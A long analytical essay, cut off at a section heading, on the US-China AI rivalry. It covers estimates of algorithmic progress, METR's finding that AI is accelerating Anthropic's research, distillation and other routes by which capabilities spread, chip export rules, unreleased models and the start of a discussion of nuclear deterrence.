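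Chinese policy also fits poorly with the idea that two countries are racing toward the same goal. Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers wanted AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and were not aiming for AGI. He said their priorities were cheaper models, wide adoption, robots and other physical uses, and independence from foreign chips. China's Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese firms supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips. On Ding's theory, this emphasis on adoption could bring China more power than having the best model would.

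It is harder to say how far these are China's real preferences. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different direction to constraints on industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. Chinese laboratories have less compute and capital than American ones, so they have had to find more efficient algorithms, such as designs that use only part of a model for each word. If chips became plentiful, the laboratories might use the same methods to pursue AGI, which DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about. China's armed forces have also long wanted AI for defence and attack.

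Official aims may be changing too. The American and Chinese presidents planned to continue a dialogue on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the White House had begun to call the subject "superintelligence".

### Whether AI agents make adoption faster

The main reply to the sceptics is that their examples are all technologies that people had to learn to use. Factory owners had to redesign their plants around electric motors, and navies had to retrain admirals to use aircraft carriers. AI agents, by contrast, can write the software that connects them to an organisation's systems, and can do some jobs without anyone retraining the people who did them before. In Horowitz's terms, this would move many uses of AI from the right-hand column of the table to the left, where little reorganisation is needed. Who gains would then depend on money and compute. An advance that was cheap to copy would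 spread quickly, and one that needed enormous compute would favour the United States and perhaps China.

Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that the second outcome could become permanent if frontier models keep needing vast amounts of compute and also become able to improve themselves rapidly. Latecomers might then lack the time to train engineers and spread the technology, which Ding's theory assumes they have.

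Some signs point to faster adoption. SamSearch's *Pentagon Accelerates AI and Drone Programs with $54.6B Investment* reports that the number of AI users in the Pentagon rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in one year. Segal notes that American forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Yet a soldier who uses AI to draft a report adds to the user count without changing how the army fights. Similarly, the British navy used its carriers, but to spot targets for battleships. Changes in units' tactics, promotions or chain of command because of AI would be better evidence, and the fate of Replicator suggests that such changes are still difficult.

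The pace of change probably differs between kinds of military work. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, which takes place entirely inside computers, whereas logistics slow down physical warfare. The Pentagon's proposed drone spending includes $13.5 billion for depots, containers and transport, which no algorithm can deliver overnight. An algorithmic advance could therefore change what a state can do to a rival's networks within weeks but take years to affect ships, factories and armies. A government that relies on the slower timetable could be right about most of its forces and still be unprepared for cyberwarfare, where AI agents need no new equipment.

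## How fast AI algorithms improve and whom the gains favour

Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve range from about twofold to about sixtyfold a year. At the lowest rate, a state with a tenth of its rival's chips would need more than three years to match what the rival can do today, compared with seven months at the highest rate. The estimates differ mainly because researchers measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress.

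### What a compute-equivalent gain measures

If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) to reach the same level, the compute-equivalent gain is *f*(*C*). A method here includes the network's design, the training procedure, and how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more training text.

Earlier researchers usually gave the gain from better algorithms as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat it as depending on the computing power used in training, because the same change of method can help a large training run more than a small one. If a new method brings a tenfold gain at every scale, and a university and a large company both adopt it, the company's relative lead stays the same. If the gain is fivefold for the university and fiftyfold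 for the company, that lead grows.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in three ways. The most direct is to train models with and without an improvement and compare the compute each needs to reach the same score. This gives clean results, but few people can afford to do it with large models. The second is to fit a curve to data from hundreds of past models to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. This covers large models too, but methods and compute improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The third is to find the smallest training run, or the lowest price, that had achieved a given score by each date. This needs no experiments, but it counts everything that reduces compute or price, including copying and price wars as well as real inventions.

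### Why the estimates differ

Most forecasts rely on a figure from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a curve to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, and put the gain over the whole period at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and Fogelson's team cites a later correction that accounts for compute and efficiency rising together, which may cut the total by about a factor of ten. Spread over eleven years, that would lower the yearly rate only to about twofold.

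Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and their data end before reasoning models appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other researchers, puts many tests on a common scale so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year.

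*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses the third approach, gives a much higher estimate for 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slopes differ between levels, so the overall estimate depends on how one combines them. The median slope gives 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement gives about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

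This estimate includes the later stages of training, which probably explains part of the difference. It also measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to do something that somebody has already done. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and often has a finished model to imitate. If it trains on a stronger model's outputs, it benefits from compute that someone else used and that its own total leaves out. So a catch-up rate of 60-fold does not mean that developers at the frontier get 60 times more out of the same chips each year.

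Two other estimates concern the price of running an existing model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test scores with old price lists from April 2024 onwards and found that the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Stronger competition and cheaper chips can also lower prices. To limit the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which sell near cost because anyone may run them. After also removing the effect of falling hardware prices, they attributed the remaining fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost fell about 13-fold a year, without adjusting for competition or hardware prices.

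| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given score | About 6-fold |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Training compute for a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model, better algorithms only | About 3-fold |
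| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Running a model, all causes | About 13-fold |

Training costs limit who can build an AI system, but a state that can't train a frontier model still gains from cheaper operation if it can buy or copy one, because it can run more copies. These gains are largest for the newest abilities. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of achieving the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. The figures for software engineering are much less certain, because they rest on 19 models and have a margin of error wide enough to include no progress.

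Companies know more than outsiders about how much of their progress comes from algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if finding better algorithms takes a great deal of compute.

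### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and Fogelson's team tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called ablation. The components included the way the network records word order and the rule that adjusts its parameters during training. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the newer components was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline, because some of the improvements have overlapping effects.

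The team could not test everything, so they took three more estimates from the literature. Networks that use only some of their parts for each word contribute about a factor of two, better training data about three, and better ways of cutting text into pieces about 1.6. Combined with the team's own results, these gains come to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They looked for it by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. When they put the older components back into the transformer, it needed more compute but improved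 with size at almost the same rate. This suggests that the newer components helped small and large developers about equally, while the change of architecture helped large developers more.

If these trends are extended to a large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the change from LSTMs to early transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. A correction in 2022 contributes another factor of 3.7, after researchers found that developers with more compute had been enlarging their models too much and their training data too little. The remaining inventions contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A further factor of 6.5 is unexplained, though better data or many small improvements might account for it.

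Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than others. For a small developer, the gain over eleven years was less than 100-fold, or less than 1.6-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny training run by today's standards, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, whereas chips improve about 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law.

How much more a larger developer gains depends on how much more compute it has. The team assumes that training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and finds that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM then grows by 63 per cent a year. These figures imply that a developer with ten times the compute gets roughly twice the gain from the same change of method. A second-place state with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore have a handicap, but not a crippling one. For a group with a millionth of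 the leader's compute, the gain would be about a hundred times smaller. The finding is therefore more reassuring about small groups training their own dangerous systems than about a rival great power.

It also shows that a rate of progress means little without a baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers that all use the same methods seems to grow 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs of equal performance, but shows no growth in efficiency when compared with slightly simpler transformers. A government could therefore be told, correctly, that the figure for algorithmic progress was high and still rising in a year when nobody had invented anything.

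A method whose value grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A state with few chips could read about such a method, or steal it, without recognising its value. The best-equipped laboratories therefore have an advantage in recognising discoveries as well as in using them. For the same reason, a limit on compute would probably slow the search for better algorithms.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the experiments used very small models, and the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating far beyond them. LSTMs might do better at large sizes if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. There is stronger evidence that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs, because other researchers had found the same in speech recognition. But the case that progress favours the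 well-equipped rests mostly on one invention, the transformer, from 2017. It is unknown whether the next important method will behave like the transformer or like the many small improvements.

### Access for followers and performance for leaders

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects that occur together. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of ability as the compute it requires falls. The performance effect is that every actor can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Actors with the most compute reach new levels first, so they can stay ahead while dangerous abilities spread to others.

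A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and full access to new methods must wait until methods become ten times as efficient to match the leader's present model. That takes about 25 months if efficiency triples each year, 10 months if it grows 16-fold a year, and 7 months if it grows 60-fold. If the follower learns of each method six months late, the wait is six months longer.

But the leader uses the new methods too. When the follower reaches the leader's earlier level, the leader can still train a model that needs ten times the compute the follower has. A state can therefore be only seven months behind and still have no prospect of catching up.

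The example keeps both sides' chips fixed. Suppose instead that the leader's training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and Fogelson's team uses, and that the follower can't get any more chips. With methods improving threefold a year, the follower still matches today's leading model after 25 months. But after five years it has only reached the level the leader had about 45 months earlier, so its delay keeps growing even as it improves.

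The access effect matters most for abilities that are dangerous as soon as a rival has them at all, and for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once two armies can both recognise nearly every tank in a photograph, a better model adds little advantage. The performance effect matters most in open-ended contests, such as finding flaws in software before an opponent does or discovering the next method. It is stronger if gains grow with scale, if leaders add chips faster than followers, or if new methods stay secret.

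Pilz and his co-authors point out that being first also gives large developers time to warn governments and help prepare defences, because they usually find new dangers before anyone else can reproduce them. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, a developer with ten times the compute of its rivals would have about seven months' lead.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The rates given so far describe progress made mainly by people. In November 2026 METR reported that this had begun to change at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not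 have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. The rest of the evidence is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check that Anthropic's progress sped up, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause.

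*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must be speeding up individual researchers far more than twofold if the conclusion is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on both training compute and methods, so for better methods alone to double the pace of overall progress, they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half or three times. Finding methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a threefold speed-up in discovery requires a ninefold increase in research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI speeds up individual researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

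The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation for the doubling in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that change to AI systems doing research, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because the same technique reached Anthropic a year later. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't, and each company has sped up only once.

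Epoch AI's data are consistent with the first half of this account. Since the first reasoning models of September 2024, the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year, versus 6 for models that don't reason. A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much reasoning can add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, as o3's score suggests, the 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress even at the faster pace.

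METR and nostalgebraist agree that causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up when it began in late 2025. METR believes that AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later, but most of its reasons for this are in the removed passages. Anthropic's future progress could help show which account is right. OpenAI's progress settled into a steady pace after its own jump. If Anthropic's does the same, late reinforcement learning becomes the better explanation. If Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating, that would be hard to explain without AI doing more of the research.

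More compute for experiments is another candidate, since a company whose researchers suddenly produce far more ideas has every reason to buy chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If labour and compute grew by the same factor, labour would deserve only 55 per cent of the credit for the resulting progress, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. One could credit AI with both contributions, since the company would not have bought so many chips without the AI researchers. Either way, AI researchers would be of limited use to a rival state that lacked the chips to test their ideas.

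Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, sees OpenAI's own report on research acceleration as a reason to doubt METR. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so its research should have sped up by a similar amount. Its researchers used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as in July, and each contributor changed about eight times as many lines of code. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. This is what we would expect if compute for experiments had become the limit, although researchers might instead be running fewer, better experiments.

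OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly around March 2026. According to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. A backlog can therefore cause a sudden jump in one company's results, and anyone who sees only the jump, as a foreign intelligence service might, could easily mistake it for the start of recursive self-improvement.

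Forecasters have mostly agreed with METR. In November the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, sharply shortened its forecasts. Everyone who wrote its update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. However, their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so their forecast is not independent support for METR's finding. *AI software progress*, a collection of Epoch AI's work, provides a different kind of evidence. Contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in spring 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. In the same collection, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of artificial researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their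 work and combining the results.

On the public evidence, AI probably now speeds up research at the leading companies by a meaningful amount, but it is uncertain whether it accounts for most of the doubling. The effect on rival states depends on who receives the new methods. Suppose methods that used to improve threefold a year now improve ninefold, making two years' progress in one. If they spread to everyone, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute matches the leader's present model in 13 months instead of 25. If the leader keeps them secret and the follower continues at the old pace, the follower still needs 25 months, and by then it would need 100 times its compute to catch up with the leader, up from ten times at the start.

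A follower might not notice this speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain Anthropic's public models. Only the unreleased models rule that out. Even well-informed people underestimated the change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose model of software progress Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A foreign government that judged by published models alone would have had even less reason to expect a doubling.

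## How capabilities spread and how long a lead lasts

Since 2023, the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Rivals can acquire a new ability in several ways at once, and the fastest way largely determines how long a lead lasts.

### How an ability reaches a rival

A rival may obtain a method, a finished model, or only a model's answers. A method is most useful to a state with many chips. Someone else has already done the computing needed to train a finished model, so even a state with few chips can use one to catch up at once, but it doesn't learn how to build the next one.

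Methods spread quickly through published research, since anyone can read a paper the day it appears. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their competitors soon built on it. But leading companies now keep many of their best methods secret, and researchers with few chips may overlook a published method that helps only at large scale.

People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from breaking down. They can be useful to a new employer within months. Large companies limit how much one person can take by dividing their secrets among many employees, and few people move to a rival state. Techniques can spread slowly even between nearby companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, but if nostalgebraist's account is right, large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a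 year after it reached OpenAI.

A rival can also rediscover a method. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described its own method. The newsletter Interconnects describes DeepSeek as extremely quick to change course, more so than many American companies. A laboratory that knows something is possible still needs chips to run the experiments that show how to do it, so a shortage of chips slows it down.

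Theft can transfer either a method or a finished model. Copying takes little time once a thief has access, so how fast capabilities spread this way depends mainly on security. A frontier model is a very large file, so a company can protect it partly by limiting how much data leaves its network. A method may fit on a few pages or in one engineer's memory, which makes it much harder to guard. Successful thieves don't disclose what they took, so no one can tell from the public record how much of any country's progress comes from theft.

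Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model, including small states and private groups, can use its full capabilities. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a study for Epoch AI, that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The need for hardware slows their spread only a little. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that many, but a company, a university or almost any government could buy or rent them.

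### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation is attractive because developers pay for a hard answer once and can reuse it. But it transfers only selected skills, not everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced chips.

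American companies restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic later told the US Senate that Alibaba had done the same, with 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation. China's commerce ministry answered that distillation is a neutral and common technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

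EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these accusations shows how much distillation shortens the American lead. The Anthropic executive who put the lead at six to nine months, and at 12 to 18 without distillation, was in effect claiming that distillation halves it. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

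Better evidence may come soon, because distillation has become harder. By July Anthropic was closing accounts involved in it "on the order of millions" a week, as Seth reported. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, the Chinese lag should grow over the next year. But a new American limit on chips took effect in the same month, so it will be hard to tell the two causes apart.

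Blocking one route by which capabilities spread extends a lead only until rivals catch up by the next fastest route. If distillation takes seven months and rediscovery takes 15, stopping all distillation would add eight months to the lead. Stopping only rediscovery would add nothing, because rivals could still catch up through distillation.

### Why measures of the gap disagree

Like Epoch AI, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), has estimated the gap in months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 does the same in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), measuring Kimi K3 on two indexes. Stanford University, Bloomberg Intelligence and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily give percentages instead. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure appears in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's appears in *China narrowing AI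 gap with US* (2026).

| Estimate | Models and period | Chinese or open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.5 months |
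| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

The percentages are the least informative figures, because a gap in test scores shrinks as both sides approach full marks, even if one remains just as far behind in time. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's ratings across all its tests imply that GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found in March that the gap could be from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the method. Every percentage in the table falls within that range, so the changes between March and October may reflect differences in method as much as progress.

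Developers also choose which tests to report. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. SPAR found that developers' reported scores were five percentage points too high on average, which is more than most of the gaps in dispute, and that American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in this. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained for.

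Single scores are imprecise as well. Moonshot's K2.6 model, from April 2026, scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, with an error range of 148 to 159. The frontier has recently advanced about 14 points a year, so that 11-point range represents about nine months of progress. Some of this error probably affects all models alike, which makes comparisons between them more reliable than the range suggests, but a difference of a month or two is still weak evidence of a lead.

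The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The seven-month average begins in 2023, whereas the four-month average covers early 2026. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so on Epoch AI's index China can't have been much more than four months behind in early 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months does conflict with this, and I think most of the difference comes from the unpublished tests.

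Lag is usually measured backward, to the date when the leaders were as good as the follower is now. A government that wants to know how long a lead lasts needs to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's newest model. For Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, scaling01 put that time at nine to 11 months, about twice the backward lag of Kimi K3. The forward figure is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is the relevant one if a single new ability would give its owner an advantage.

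### DeepSeek R1 and the two readings of chip controls

R1's release in January 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The Chinese reading of R1 was that American chip controls had failed, and the American reading was that they needed tightening. Epoch AI's data lend some support to both.

The argument that controls had failed is based on R1's efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced a month later, took almost 90 times as many and scored about the same. The comparison favors R1 because it worked through problems before answering and the listed version of Grok 3 did not. Still, a shortage of chips had evidently not stopped DeepSeek from building a model close to the best at the time.

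DeepSeek's later progress suggests that the controls did have an effect. In December 2025 it released V3.2, which took only about 5 per cent more training compute than R1 and scored about five points higher. The frontier rose by about 12 points in the same period. OpenAI's GPT-5, by a rough estimate, had used 16 times as much compute as R1. Better methods kept DeepSeek improving with nearly constant compute, but it lost ground to companies that had both better methods and more chips. DeepSeek may have had other reasons to keep its training runs small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

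### Kimi K3 and the largest models

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model. Estimates that China was six to 12 months behind had reassured American officials, but the mood changed after the announcement, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) shows. In Moonshot's published results on 35 tests, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on 12.

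Those tests favoured K3's strengths. Two thirds of them concerned images or work as an agent, and none covered computer security, biology or advanced mathematics. On a hard mathematics test that Epoch AI ran, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found a wider gap. Given 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. China had nearly caught up in some kinds of programming but remained well behind in exploiting software flaws, an ability that armed forces care about.

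Interconnects put the overall gap after Moonshot's K3 at perhaps three to five months and contrasted K3 with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had been early to adopt a new kind of training, whereas Moonshot succeeded by doing familiar things well on a large scale. R1 is therefore better evidence of how fast ideas spread, and K3 of whether Chinese companies could still find enough chips. Apparently they could, partly by using chips abroad. In November people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing access to overseas computing power could double the interval between its major releases, from six months to a year or longer.

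That forecast gives a rough idea of how much of Moonshot's compute is outside China. If the interval depends on how long training takes, it would double if Moonshot lost half its compute. If the interval depends on research, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures suggest, it would double only if Moonshot lost three quarters of its compute.

### How chip controls and algorithms affect each other

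A shortage of chips gives AI developers a stronger reason to make their algorithms efficient. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. If Z.AI publishes the design, American companies can use it with far more chips. Export controls on chips may therefore push a rival towards discoveries that help the country that imposed the controls.

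The same shortage also slows the search for better methods, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. DeepSeek's record in 2025 shows that a laboratory can keep improving its models for a year on roughly the same training budget. But nobody knows what it would have found with ten times as many chips for experiments, or how much it learned from American models.

The United States has loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China but tightened those on renting them to Chinese companies. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.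 Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule applies above a fixed amount of processing power, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counting linked data centres together. Fast algorithmic progress will weaken any such threshold. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need about five months to repeat R1's training. If methods improve threefold a year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under three weeks. The rule would still keep Chinese companies from renting enough compute in one place to train a frontier model, since frontier models will also have advanced.

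On 16 October China's government proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the government promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

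These exemptions leave open the main route by which Chinese AI spreads abroad, so the draft would probably do little to slow that spread at first. But it would give Beijing a legal means to stop future releases. Washington has meanwhile given up a similar power through the November rule, which formally abolishes an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

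### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings compare released models, but the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview. The company announced the model on 7 April for limited use, and the general public first got one of similar ability, Fable 5, in June. Anyone judging Anthropic by its public products during those three and a half months would have underestimated its capabilities.

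To estimate the real gap, one has to take the gap between public releases, add the time the leader held its model back, and subtract the time the follower did. If a Chinese model comes out five months after an equally capable American one, and the American company held its model back for three and a half months while the Chinese company waited two weeks, the real gap is eight months. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring, makes a similar correction, putting the public gap at under two months and the true gap, allowing for Mythos, at about six.

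The correction will grow if American companies hold models back for longer. In July, scaling01 suspected that legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities was already leading them to do so, and argued that K3 would have looked much less impressive beside their next generation. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though companies with few chips and many competitors have good reason to release what they have.

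Both governments can misjudge the balance as a result. American officials who see K3 near the top of a ranking may think their lead has almost gone and refuse to slow down, even though they are still months ahead. Chinese officials may believe they have nearly caught up, which would make them less inclined to attack out of fear until a release or an intelligence report showed them how far behind they were. The shift in power would then look sudden, even if progress had been steady. A more suspicious government might assume its rival's unreleased models are far stronger than they are. American companies could reduce these errors by publishing test results for models they don't release, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, but they would also be showing rivals what is possible.

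## Whether AI can threaten nuclear retaliation

The worst thing a government could suspect about a rival's unreleased AI is that it can find the government's nuclear weapons in time for the rival to destroy them. Fear of nuclear retaliation limits what even a much stronger state can do to others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. If AI removed that limit, a lead in AI could give a state the decisive strategic advantage that supporters of an AI race hope for.

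### How nuclear forces survive a first strike

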